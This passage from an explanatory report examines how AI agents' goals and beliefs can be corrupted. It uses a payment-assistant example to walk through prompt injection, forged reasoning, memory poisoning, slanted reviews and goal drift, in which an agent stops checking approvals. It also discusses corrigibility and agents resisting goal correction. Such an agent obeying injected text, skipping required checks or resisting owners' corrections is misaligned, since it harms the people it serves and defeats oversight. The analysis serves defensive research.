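# Behavioural integrity of AI agents: what it means for goals and beliefs to stay uncorrupted

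## How an AI agent holds goals and beliefs, and how they can be altered

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a program or paying a bill. Behavioural integrity means roughly that the agent keeps acting for the goals its owners set and on information that nobody has corrupted. This is hard to secure because an agent holds its goals, and much of its information, as ordinary text, and outsiders can often add to that text. For example, a conventional payments program runs the same way whatever a supplier types into the reference field of an invoice, but an agent processes that field with the same model that processes its instructions, so the supplier's text can change what the agent does.

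Here, an agent's goal is whatever directs its choice of actions, and a belief is information on which that choice relies. Neither term is meant as a claim about an inner life. The word "agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. For security work, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, propose treating an agent as a compound system in which one or more language models operate together with memory and tools. On that view, the model is only part of the agent, so an agent can have a sound model and still have a memory full of false information.

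### One cycle of an agent

A company might use an AI assistant to handle supplier invoices. The assistant reads the accounts mailbox and can make payments. It has instructions to pay only invoices that finance has approved, and to ask before paying anything above £5,000.

The harness is the ordinary software that connects the assistant's model to the mailbox. It assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. At each step the model receives the context, a single body of text containing all the instructions, history, notes and tool results. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. At the start the context contains only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets guidelines. The user types a request, such as to deal with the morning's invoices, and the harness adds it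 to the context. The harness then sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer. Here it calls the mail tool. The tool fetches the new messages, and the harness adds them to the context and sends it all back to the model. The loop runs until the model returns a final answer.

The model retains nothing between these calls, so the approval rule can affect the fortieth step only if the harness sends it again at that step. The harness also resends everything else in the context, so an email that came in at step two can still influence a payment at step forty.

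Many agents also write to persistent memory, information that the harness stores after one session and supplies to the model in later ones. The assistant might record that a supplier, Harlow Print, has moved offices. Weeks later, the harness adds the note to a fresh context without the conversation that produced it. The model cannot check the note unless the harness also kept its provenance (a record of where the information came from and what has happened to it since). The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can thus carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely, even after the original source is gone.

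### Where the goal sits, and where the beliefs sit

The invoice assistant's goal is written down in several places. The developer's version is in the system prompt and the user's is in the request. The model then writes a plan, perhaps to list the invoices, check each for approval, pay the approved ones and report back. Forming, tracking and updating such plans are among an agent's core capabilities, according to *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. On a long job, the harness may also save a task record, a summary that replaces older history once the context fills up.

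The plan and the task record paraphrase the agent's goal and can omit parts of it. If the record reads "eleven invoices left to pay", the approval condition is missing from the record but still in the system prompt. The agent then has two versions of its goal, and how it handles the next payment depends on which version has more influence on the model's output.

An agent's beliefs, like its goals, are stored in several places. General knowledge, such as what an invoice normally looks like, is in the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Particular facts come from the context, persistent memory and documents that a search tool retrieves. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes the context as short-term memory that tracks the state of the current task, and places long-term memory in searchable stores outside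 the model. Tampering with the weights, for instance by poisoning training data, can cause the same harm but is not covered here.

A false belief can do as much damage as a false goal. Nichols and colleagues point out that an agent with a false picture of its environment will make different decisions, whether the error began outside the agent or within it. For example, an assistant may follow all its instructions and still send money to a thief because it is wrong about who the recipient is.

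The border between goals and beliefs is not always clear. A stored note that finance has pre-approved everything from Harlow Print is worded as a fact but acts as a new instruction. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an OWASP article by the co-lead of its work on memory poisoning, argues that memory files and local settings are part of the agent's trusted operating environment and should be scrutinised as credentials are. Where a memory is placed also matters. Until version 2.1.50, the harness of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code put user memories into the system prompt, where text carries the most authority.

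### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software keeps code separate from data. Choi and colleagues trace the weakness of agents to the lack of a similar enforced boundary in their context. They divide the context into instructions (the system prompt and the user's request) and agent data (everything the agent generates or retrieves as it runs). The data is not meant to control the agent, but it still influences it, because an assistant that ignored its emails would be useless.

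The harness tags each stretch of text with its role (system, user, the model's own reasoning, tool output), and developers train models to give the roles different authority. A model should treat a tool result as information, never as an instruction. But the tags are part of the same stream as the text they label, and the model has to learn to act on them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how well models learn this. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an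 average probability of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which should have made all of it register as user text, the figure was still 85%, so the way the text sounded had overridden its label.

Another of their experiments suggests that this internal activity affects behaviour. They planted forged reasoning in requests that the models should have refused, then had a second model rewrite the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing. The share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%. For ordinary planted commands, the evidence is only correlational. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

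Models' confusion over roles varies widely. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in 0–2% of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. They think the models resisted the plain command because they recognised a familiar attack, which would give little protection against unfamiliar ones. They base this explanation largely on other groups' findings, because their own probes measure role confusion rather than memorisation.

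Perfect separation of instructions from data would still leave a gap. Within the data, some items come from a trustworthy mechanism, such as the sender field that the mail service fills in, and others from whoever wrote the message. Choi and colleagues put the two possible confusions side by side. In a simplified version of their notation, M is the model's output, I the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text an attacker adds:

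- Injected instruction: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)
- Injected data: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The left side of both lines shows where the attacker's text actually is, in the untrusted data. The right side shows where it appears to be, judging by what the model does. The model treats an injected instruction as if the user had typed it, and injected data as if the mail service had verified it. For example, part of a stranger's email can pass for a separate message from finance approving the invoice. The assistant then carries out its intended task based on a forged approval. A defence that only keeps commands out of the instructions can't stop this attack, because the injected text contains no command.

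### Five changes to the invoice assistant

A supplier's email contains a command to pay the attached invoice at once and skip approval, written in text that a human reader would overlook. If the assistant complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection by placing instructions in untrusted content so that the agent follows them as if a principal had given them. A principal is a person or organisation entitled to instruct the agent, such as its user or operator, and untrusted content is text that no principal wrote or vouched for. Practitioners call this attack on the agent's goal indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, someone types the malicious instructions straight into the system.

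Memory poisoning takes longer. It puts false or hostile content into persistent memory, where it affects later sessions. For example, an attacker sends the assistant new bank details for Harlow Print, and the assistant saves them. The following month, a genuine invoice arrives from Harlow Print, finance approves it, the harness supplies the stored note, and the money goes to the attacker. The payment follows the approval rule, and no hostile message needs to be present when it is made. An attacker can also poison memory through repetition. In an OWASP example, an attacker keeps reinforcing a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent records charter flights as free. If several agents share one memory, a false entry can mislead all of them.

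Suppose the user asks which of two printing firms should get next year's contract. The assistant searches for reviews and finds slanted ones that one of the firms has posted across the web. Each review may be accurate on its own. This is judgement manipulation, which means biasing an agent's assessment with content that contains no instructions. A filter that looks for commands will not catch it, and the line between such material and ordinary advertising is not obvious.

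An agent's goal can also shift during a long session without any outside interference. The assistant has two hundred invoices to clear by Friday, and the user has twice asked it to hurry. Checking for approval is slow, so sometime after the hundredth invoice it begins to pay first and check afterwards, and by the end it has stopped checking. This gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long task is called goal drift. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recognises harm from agents that pursue a benign request in a way the user never intended. An attacker can also aim for this result. In one OWASP scenario, someone feeds an agent small sub-goals until its plan has moved away from the original objective. An auditor who saw only the payments might not be able to tell whether the agent had drifted on its own or been manipulated.

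Finally, the user deliberately raises the limit from £5,000 to £8,000, and the assistant's behaviour changes at once. Mechanically, this resembles the hidden command, since new text enters the context and different payments follow. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and whether that person was entitled to give the instruction. The model must infer both from the context unless the harness tracks them. Any workable account of integrity has to allow this change but rule out the same change when a forged email requests it.

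### The labels practitioners use

OWASP published its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, with help from more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). Two entries cover most of this section's subject: Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, describes ASI01 as an agent steered towards someone else's objectives, and ASI06 as poisoned context or memory that steers what an agent does later (Sotiropoulos, 2026). Some of the slides use the entries' draft names, Agent Behavior Hijack and Memory & Context Injection.

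MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers manipulating an agent's context to change its responses or actions persistently. An adversary can do this through the agent's memory or, in the variant called *Thread*, through malicious instructions that last for the rest of a conversation, which may span several sessions. In a shared channel, one participant's message can change how the agent treats everybody else. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers material planted where an agent's tools will retrieve it, explicitly including false or misleading information as well as commands.

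Neither body has classified the invoice cases. Applied to them, the published definitions give something like this:

| Change to the assistant | Nearest OWASP entry | Nearest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in an email | ASI01 | AML.T0080, Thread |
| False note of bank details | ASI06 | AML.T0080, Memory |
| Slanted supplier reviews | ASI06 | AML.T0099 |
| Speed displaces approval | ASI10, Rogue Agents | None of these |
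| User raises the limit | None | None |

Some cases don't fit these categories neatly. OWASP defines ASI01 by what happens to the goal and ASI06 by where the malicious content is stored, so a hidden command that the assistant saves to memory belongs under both. In an example from Sotiropoulos that resembles the false bank note, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to declare a supplier payment safe, and a finance employee approves the fraud. He files it under a third heading, Human–Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), because the harm depends on the employee's misplaced confidence. Drift fits the categories least well. The slides list it as a cause of rogue agents, along with repeated injections and compromised components, but the ATLAS entries all start with an adversary, and the long session has no adversary.

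## Definitions of integrity for an agent's goals and beliefs

The assistant that drifts into paying first and checking afterwards still has the approval rule, unchanged, in its system prompt. Whether its goal has changed depends on what counts as the goal. The goal could be the stored record, such as the sentence in the system prompt or a line in the task file. It could be an internal representation, a pattern in the model's activity that stands for the goal while the model computes its next output. Or it could be a disposition, meaning what the agent would do across a range of situations, including many that never occur. The same three definitions apply to beliefs. The note of Harlow Print's bank details is a record, the model may represent those details internally as the right ones, and the assistant is disposed to send money to that account.

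These usually agree, but they can differ. In drift, the record stays the same while the disposition changes. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) describes another way this can happen, called interface volatility. A company replaces the model inside an agent but keeps the same memory store, tool descriptions and goal records. The agent gets worse because the harness relied on habits of the old model that the new one lacks, such as trusting a stored memory over its general knowledge. The record can also be corrupt while the agent's conduct stays sound, as when an attacker plants a false note and the model disregards it. Internal representations can also differ from the record, as Ye and colleagues found when they changed the role tags.

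The choice of definition affects what anyone can test. A checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, can show that a record is the same as it was yesterday. There is no comparable check for a disposition, so a tester can only sample it by varying the agent's situation and watching what the agent does. Probes can read some of a model's internal representations, but testers need further evidence to show that the model acts on what a probe finds.

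### Protection from unauthorised change

Integrity is one of three basic aims of computer security, alongside confidentiality and availability. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* defines it as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of the data is verifiable. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, adapt the idea to the most advanced AI models. They define a system as having integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour, and they apply this definition to the model's weights, its training data and the infrastructure that trains and runs it.

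This definition fits an agent's context badly. When the invoice assistant opens a supplier's email, the harness adds the text to the context, as its developers intended, and the supplier was free to send the email. If the assistant then redirects a payment because of the email, it is hard to say which modification was unauthorised.

Banerjee and Aarne give a similar example. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. The researcher needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. This counts as an integrity attack only if permission to publish text does not include permission to shape the behaviour of systems that process it. The relevant authorisation is permission to influence the system, which ordinary file permissions do not record.

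In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba defined a subsystem as having integrity if people can trust it to adhere to "a well-defined code of behavior". The definition does not require the code to be good. An outside authority checks at the start that the program behaves properly, and the integrity problem is to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards.

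Biba separated direct threats, such as overwriting a program's files, from indirect ones, in which a program is harmed by using data or procedures that a malicious party prepared. He compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison hidden in food. He held that to block indirect threats, a system has to know at every access where the information ultimately came from and what path it took (its provenance). Prompt injection and memory poisoning are both indirect threats in this sense.

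His strict policy gives an integrity level to every subject s (an active program) and every object o (a file or other store), and has three rules:

- Reading: s may read o only if level(s) ≤ level(o)
- Writing: s may write to o only if level(o) ≤ level(s)
- Invoking: s₁ may invoke s₂ only if level(s₂) ≤ level(s₁)

A program may therefore read only from objects at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to objects no more trustworthy than itself. Suppose information passes from object o₁ through program s₁ to object o₂. The writing rule gives level(o₂) ≤ level(s₁) and the reading rule gives level(s₁) ≤ level(o₁), so level(o₂) ≤ level(o₁). The same holds for a chain of any length, so information cannot flow from a less trusted object to a more trusted one.

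An assistant that can pay bills must be a high-level subject, because the payment system is a high-level object and the writing rule bars lower-level subjects from writing to it. Emails from strangers are low-level objects, so the reading rule forbids the assistant to open the accounts mailbox. It would also forbid any similarly powerful agent to search the web. These restrictions would protect the agent from strangers but prevent it from doing its job. MITRE acknowledged that the strict policy makes many objects inaccessible to a program, and described some alternatives.

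Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted object it has read: new level(s) = min(level(s), level(o)). The assistant can open the mailbox, but once it reads an email from a stranger, it can no longer make payments. MITRE found this behaviour "rather disagreeable", since a program can lock itself out of objects it needs and only a restart restores its level. For an agent, a restart means a fresh context. Persistent memory undermines this remedy because a note that the assistant saved after reading the email also has a low level, and the next session drops to that level as soon as it reads the note.

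The ring policy keeps levels fixed but drops the reading rule, so any program may read anything and is responsible for checking what it reads. Purdue University's course notes on these models point out that this assumes programs can process their inputs correctly. An agent that can read the open web and make payments is in effect running under the ring policy, and the evidence on role confusion gives reason to doubt that language models can process their inputs correctly.

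Biba also described a variant that tracks possible corruption without blocking anything. Each object carries a corruption level, which is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. An accounts department could use these levels to find the stored notes that trace back to strangers' emails, without stopping the assistant from reading its mail.

A decade later David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), started from bookkeeping instead of military practice. In their model, people can change protected data only by running transformation procedures, which are programs that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. Separate verification procedures check that the data is valid. The model also divides duties, so that the person who approves an invoice cannot be the one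 who pays it. A transformation procedure may accept data from outside only if, for every possible value of that data, it makes a valid change or no change.

This suits an agent better than Biba's reading rule because it lets untrusted data in through a checkpoint. It also limits what the language model can be trusted to do. An auditor could certify a short program that takes an invoice number from an email, looks it up in finance's approval table and rejects anything it cannot find, but nobody knows how to certify a language model for every possible email. The approach therefore works where the decisive step is simple enough for ordinary software.

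Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, offered a definition, noninterference, that leaves mechanisms aside and considers only effects. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, summarises it as follows: one domain is noninterfering with another if no action by the first can influence the outputs that the other later sees. In symbols, let w be any sequence of inputs to the system, and purge(w) the same sequence with everything that group G did deleted. Then G is noninterfering with group H if, for every w:

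output to H after w = output to H after purge(w)

The definition protects secrecy when G holds the secrets and H is trying to infer them. It protects integrity when G is the untrusted party. For example, if G is the people who email the assistant and H is the bank that receives its payment orders, deleting all the emails should leave the payment orders unchanged. Taken literally, this is again too strong, because a genuine invoice also arrives by email and should lead to a payment once finance approves it. Later versions of the theory permit influence through a named intermediary, which here would be the approval table. The definition's lasting contribution is its counterfactual form. A log of one run is not enough to determine whether the emails interfered, because that depends on what the system would have done without them.

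### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that defences for agents have multiplied without agreement on what they should achieve. They base their model on compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the machine code does what the source code prescribes, and this has been proved for CompCert, a realistic C compiler. An agent likewise turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the calls into operations on a computer. It has integrity if those operations faithfully reflect what the user intended.

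The analogy is weakest at its starting point, because an instruction like "Deal with the morning's invoices" lacks the precise meaning that a C program gives us to check the result against. Somebody has to work out the intent before anyone can say whether the agent preserved it.

Qu and colleagues divide the property into four, all of which must hold at once:

- Instruction integrity: every action traces causally to an instruction from an authenticated user, and not to injected content.
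- Data-flow integrity: data that enters the arguments of a tool call respects constraints on its provenance. The system marks sensitive data when the agent reads it, keeps the marks across sessions, and blocks calls that would carry marked data to unauthorised destinations.
- Judgement integrity: the agent's decisions derive from objectives aligned with the user's, and its reasoning withstands adversarial influence from untrusted data.
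- Tool integrity: every skill, plugin or script does only what its interface and documentation declare, with no hidden side effects.

Instruction integrity allows for delegation. A user who tells an agent to follow a recipe has authorised the recipe's steps, within the scope of that task. If the user tells the invoice assistant to do what the finance team's email thread says, the thread's instructions about invoices count as the user's own. The limits of that scope are a matter of interpretation, and a broad interpretation helps an attacker who gets a message into the thread.

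The data-flow property is needed because an agent can leak information through a call that the user wanted. In one example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, but text planted in a log file leads the agent to include private settings from the user's machine in the email. Tool integrity covers leaks through the tool itself, such as when an image-generation skill also copies the user's login key to a remote server. Earlier formal definitions assumed that tools were trustworthy, and Qu and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents such as OpenClaw, which run skills contributed by strangers.

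They argue that the four properties are sufficient by considering what an agent can do at any step: reason, construct a tool call or execute one. Judgement integrity rules out reasoning distorted by untrusted data. Instruction integrity rules out tool calls the user never intended, and data-flow integrity rules out calls that carry data where it should not go. Tool integrity rules out tools that misbehave as they run. None of the defences they reviewed secures all four properties.

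The argument covers corruption by an adversary. An agent can also go wrong at the reasoning step without an attack, if it misreads an honest request or gradually drifts from its goal during a long task.

For judgement, Qu and colleagues also give a formula. Let q be the user's query, d the untrusted data that the agent must read, J(q, d) the decision it reaches, and δ a perturbation, meaning content that someone injects into the data. Judgement integrity requires:

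J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ

The symbol ⊕ means applying the perturbation to the data. A perturbation is task-irrelevant if it does not change the answer a correct reasoner would produce. Their example is a research paper that praises itself as the best work in its field. The praise does not alter the paper's technical contribution, so an AI reviewer should give the same score with and without it.

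This condition has the same form as noninterference but applies to only one class of inputs, which makes it usable for an agent that has to learn from what it reads. It measures only resistance to influence, so an assistant that recommends the same printing firm whatever it reads satisfies it. Because language models vary in their answers to identical input, the equality has to hold between the probabilities of each decision, not between two single answers. Since the condition covers every irrelevant perturbation, testing can find violations but cannot show that there are none.

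### Who decides what is irrelevant

The main remaining difficulty is that "correct reasoner" could mean someone who knows the facts or someone who draws the right conclusion from the available evidence.

Whether a convincing but false notice that Harlow Print has changed banks counts as relevant depends on whether relevance is judged by the facts or by the available evidence. Judged by the facts, the notice is irrelevant because the right account hasn't changed, so an assistant that acts on it violates judgement integrity. To meet this standard, the assistant must never be deceived by a forgery, however good. But someone who had only the evidence, and reasonably found the notice credible, would update the account. If that makes the notice relevant, an assistant that sends money to the thief has kept its judgement intact. Qu and colleagues refer to the "ground-truth answer" and to a paper's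 actual contribution, which suggests that they mean the facts. However, an agent could meet only the evidence standard, even in principle.

The slanted reviews raise a further problem. Suppose one of the two printing firms posts twenty favourable reviews, all accurate. Its printing is no better than before, so the reviews are irrelevant if judged by the facts alone. But the user asked the assistant to consult reviews, and an assistant that no review could sway would be ignoring its instructions. The reviews are misleading because the firm collected the good ones and left out the rest, and a reasoner who knew this would give them little weight. Their relevance therefore depends on how they were selected, which their text does not include.

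What ought to count in a judgement also depends on the task. Reputation is a reasonable thing to consider when choosing a surgeon, though it should play no part in the anonymous review of a paper. The user could state the criteria for a particular job, or the developer could set them for everyone. In a laboratory study, the experimenter usually decides which additions should make no difference, so the measured rate of biased judgement depends on the experimenter's view of what ought to count.

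Qu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that judgement integrity is too vague to be useful. They reply that software can separate tool calls from untrusted data and check them against a policy, but it cannot separate a judgement from the evidence it rests on, and that naming the property at least exposes this gap in defences. Others might object that the four properties together are too strong for practical systems. Qu and colleagues answer that the properties set a target, much as full correctness does for ordinary programs that nobody has yet verified.

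Both replies are good reasons to state the property, but neither defines the correct reasoner. The condition is already usable where others can check the answer, such as the total on an invoice. To apply it to a choice between two decent printers, someone first has to write down the criteria for choosing.

### Agent epistemic integrity

Shen starts from a failure that can occur without an attacker, in which an agent runs for weeks and acts on outdated information. An agent has epistemic integrity if its active state stays "sufficiently coherent, inspectable, and correctable" for the actions it takes. The active state includes the facts the agent has retrieved, how certain they are, what it has already done and with what effects, and what it is committed to doing next. The definition does not require the agent's beliefs to be true. An uncertain agent meets it by acting with matching caution,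 but an agent that treats a stale note as fully reliable does not, even if the note is right.

The central argument is about what the model can observe. Suppose the harness saves a task for a later session, to email a vendor after confirming approval. In one history, the approval is still current. In the other, a later decision superseded it after the session ended. If the harness stores only the sentence, the model receives the same text either way. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two histories and view(h) the text that the model receives:

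1. view(h₁) = view(h₂).
2. The model's choice depends only on view(h), so it chooses in the same way in both histories.
3. No action is safe in both.
4. Therefore the model must go wrong in at least one.

A more capable model would do no better, because it never receives the information that distinguishes the two histories. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the model has probability p of picking an action that is safe in h₁, it has probability at most 1 − p of picking one that is safe in h₂, so its probabilities of failure in the two histories add up to at least one.

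The whole argument depends on line 3, which the vendor example does not quite satisfy. The agent could look up the approval again before sending anything, which is safe in both histories and follows the instruction in the stored sentence. The argument applies when no such check is possible, or when the check returns the same outdated record.

A crash in the middle of a payment is a harder case. Suppose the saved task is to pay invoice 114. Without a record of the attempt or access to the bank's ledger, the assistant can't tell whether the payment went through, so it must either ask a person or guess, and a wrong guess means paying the bill twice or leaving it unpaid. An agent without these records must therefore check or ask before every consequential step, or it will sometimes act wrongly.

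Shen's remedy is a contract that specifies what the harness and the model must each supply. For a belief, the harness supplies the source, the time, the scope in which it is valid, a confidence level and whether anything has superseded it. For a goal, it supplies the owner, the constraints, the conditions under which the goal stays valid and a log of updates. The model returns its conclusions with their sources and its uncertainty, and indicates whether it will continue with the goal, revise it or refer the matter to someone else. An entry for the payment limit might read "£8,000, set by the head of accounts on 3 March, replaces £5,000, valid to the end of the year". A different model could apply that entry months later without the original conversation, and a person could find and correct it.

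Such records can let a model tell the histories apart, but only if it gives them the right weight, and a replacement model may weigh them differently. The records must also be true. The injected-data attacks that Choi and colleagues describe forge this sort of trusted detail. If a harness fills in the source field using an email's own description of its origin, it makes a forgery look more trustworthy than it did on arrival.

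Shen reports no experiments and presents testing as the next step. One proposed measure is an epistemic drift rate, the fraction of active beliefs that the model uses in a way that doesn't match their actual validity after a gap in time, a change in the world or a change of model.

### Goal-content integrity and the need for correction

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent would have its own reason to keep its goals intact. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters its goals so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would judge that future terrible by its present goal, so it has reason to prevent the change. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called keeping goals intact "goal-content integrity" and listed it among the aims that would be useful to agents with almost any final goal.

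Let U measure how well things go according to the agent's present goal, and let V be some other goal. The agent compares two expected values:

E[U | its future self pursues U] and E[U | its future self pursues V]

The agent judges both options by U, because it makes the comparison with its current goal. A future self that aims at U will usually achieve more of it, so the agent does better by U if it keeps that goal. The argument applies to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom expected agents to revise their subgoals routinely as they learned more. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its final goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

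The comparison does not depend on who wants to make the change or why. An owner's considered correction can therefore score as badly under U as a thief's forged instruction. If the developers specified U incorrectly, an agent with strong goal-content integrity would protect the mistake.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentive to resist. Their test case is a shutdown button. The agent should pursue a normal goal, U_N, until somebody presses the button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, afterwards. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and it should ensure that any agent it builds behaves the same way.

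One proposal is to compensate the agent for a press, so that it has nothing to gain or lose by one. For an action a, the compensation is:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

When the designers add f(a) to the shutdown score, the agent's expected score is E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anybody presses the button, so the agent has no motive to cause or prevent a press. It also has no motive to keep the button working, because it plans as if nobody will press it. Soares and his colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

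It is unclear how much of this applies to the invoice assistant, because the argument assumes an agent that has a settled final goal, foresees the change and can do something about it. The assistant's payment limit is a line of text, which the assistant follows because developers trained the model to follow such text. If the assistant has anything like a final goal, that goal may be to do what its principals ask, in which case a higher limit serves the goal without changing it. Even so, the theory exposes a weakness in equating "uncorrupted" with "unchanged", since owners want to be able to change an agent's goal themselves while preventing strangers from doing so.

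### Authorised change and corruption

Telling an authorised change from a corrupting one requires knowing both who made it and what that person was allowed to change. A clerk may be entitled to request payments but not to raise the limit on them. Qu and colleagues' definition of instruction integrity refers to an authenticated user, which establishes the person's identity but not the extent of their authority. Shen's record of a goal's owner and constraints comes closer, provided the harness identifies the owner from a login rather than from the name signed at the bottom of an email.

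The power to change the rules needs its own protection. MITRE noticed this in access control lists, which record who may read or modify a file. On Multics, the operating system Biba was writing for, anyone who could modify a directory could rewrite the access lists inside it and give themselves any access they had been denied. An agent that can edit its own settings or standing instructions has a similar weakness. Someone who steers it for a single step can have it delete the rule that would have stopped them at the next. The payment limit is therefore safer where the assistant can read it but not change it.

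A properly authorised change can also serve a fraudster. Suppose a fraudster phones the head of accounts and persuades her that paper prices are about to jump, so she raises the limit herself. The instruction would pass every check the harness could make. The fraudster deceived her, not the agent, so this seems to fall outside the agent's integrity. The assistant might reasonably query the change, but if it overrode its principals whenever it suspected that someone had misled them, they could no longer rely on being able to correct it.

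### History or present state

Much of the disagreement between these conceptions comes from differences in what they examine. Under Biba's rules, instruction integrity and data-flow integrity, the integrity of a goal or belief depends on its history, meaning who wrote it and what it passed through. Clark and Wilson's verification procedures check its present state, as does any test of whether a belief is accurate. Goal-content integrity depends on whether a goal is the same at two times, regardless of who changed it. Shen's definition applies to the present state but requires that state to include a usable account of its history.

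General descriptions of integrity often don't separate whether information has been altered from what state it is in now. Schneier on Security describes integrity as whether information is accurate, unaltered and consistent, but information can easily have one of these properties without the others. Its examples of failed input integrity include prompt injection, which requires an attacker, and Facebook's 2021 outage, which resulted from a single mistaken command.

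Applied to the five changes to the invoice assistant, the four conceptions give roughly these verdicts:

| Change to the assistant | Computer security | Intent-to-execution integrity | Agent epistemic integrity | Goal-content integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in an email | Violated: untrusted text controls a payment | Violated: no user gave the instruction | Violated: the agent acts on a goal with no valid owner | Unclear: the final goal of serving the user may be intact |
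| False note of bank details | Violated: untrusted data reaches a trusted action | Violated, if a rule restricts where account numbers may come from | Violated, if the agent treats an unsourced note as certain | Intact: only a belief has changed |
| Slanted supplier reviews | Strict Biba forbids reading them; nobody altered a record | Violated, if the added reviews count as irrelevant | Violated, if the agent takes them for a fair sample | Intact |
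| Speed displaces approval | No unauthorised change, but the code of behaviour is broken | Violated in prose; the formula does not apply | Violated: a constraint on the goal has lapsed unnoticed | Violated, if the final goal itself has moved |
| User raises the limit | Intact | Intact | Intact, if the log retires the old limit | The agent has reason to resist, if the old limit was a final goal |

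It is unclear whether the hidden command violates goal-content integrity, even though it looks like the plainest case of a corrupted goal. If the assistant mistakes the email for a message from its user, it is still trying to serve the user, and the attack changes its behaviour by giving it a false belief about who wrote the email.

The security definitions do not handle drift well, because their rules concern the sources of data and drift happens without an outsider writing anything. MITRE recognised internal threats, in which a subsystem goes wrong by itself, but left them mainly to program verification. Qu and colleagues' prose definition requires decisions to derive from objectives aligned with the user's, and the drifting assistant's decisions fail this requirement. Their formula, however, compares decisions with and without an addition to the untrusted data, and drift involves no such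 addition. An agent could therefore satisfy the formula on every test and still stop checking for approval by the hundredth invoice.

Judging a belief by its history and judging it by its present state give the most sharply different results when a hostile source supplies a truth. Suppose a rival printer sends an email that poses as an internal memo, and so gets a correct note into the assistant's memory that Harlow Print made a late delivery in March. The belief is corrupt by its history, even though its present state is fine. The history matters because the rival chose which truth to plant, left out its own late deliveries, and could plant a false note in the same way.

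The assistant should look up the delivery dates in the company's own records and store the fact again with that source, rather than delete everything a hostile source has touched. It should look up the rival's dates too, because confirming one fact doesn't correct for how the facts were selected. Deleting everything would lose accurate information and let an attacker get rid of an inconvenient fact by sending it. One of the variants in MITRE's report has this defect. When a less trusted program writes to an object, the object's integrity level drops, so a good record would lose its level if such a program wrote the same words to it.

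The opposite case is a false belief that the agent acquired legitimately. Suppose an authorised person in finance uses the proper screen to enter Harlow Print's account number but mistypes a digit. The entry has a legitimate history, but the next payment does not reach the company. The entry breaks none of Biba's rules. Under Clark and Wilson's division of duties, a second person might catch the error by comparing the entry with the supplier's letter.

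Under Shen's definition, whether the assistant has kept its integrity depends on the record and on how the assistant uses it. If the entry shows who typed the number and when, and the assistant stops paying once the bank returns the first transfer, it has kept its integrity even though it was wrong. This seems the most useful standard for beliefs, since no agent can avoid every error but its designers can make errors easy to trace and correct. The company can then fix the wrong digit by correcting one entry, but after the rival's note it has to close the route the note came through and check everything else that arrived that way, including notes that have so far turned out to be true.

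## Experiments that poison an agent's memory

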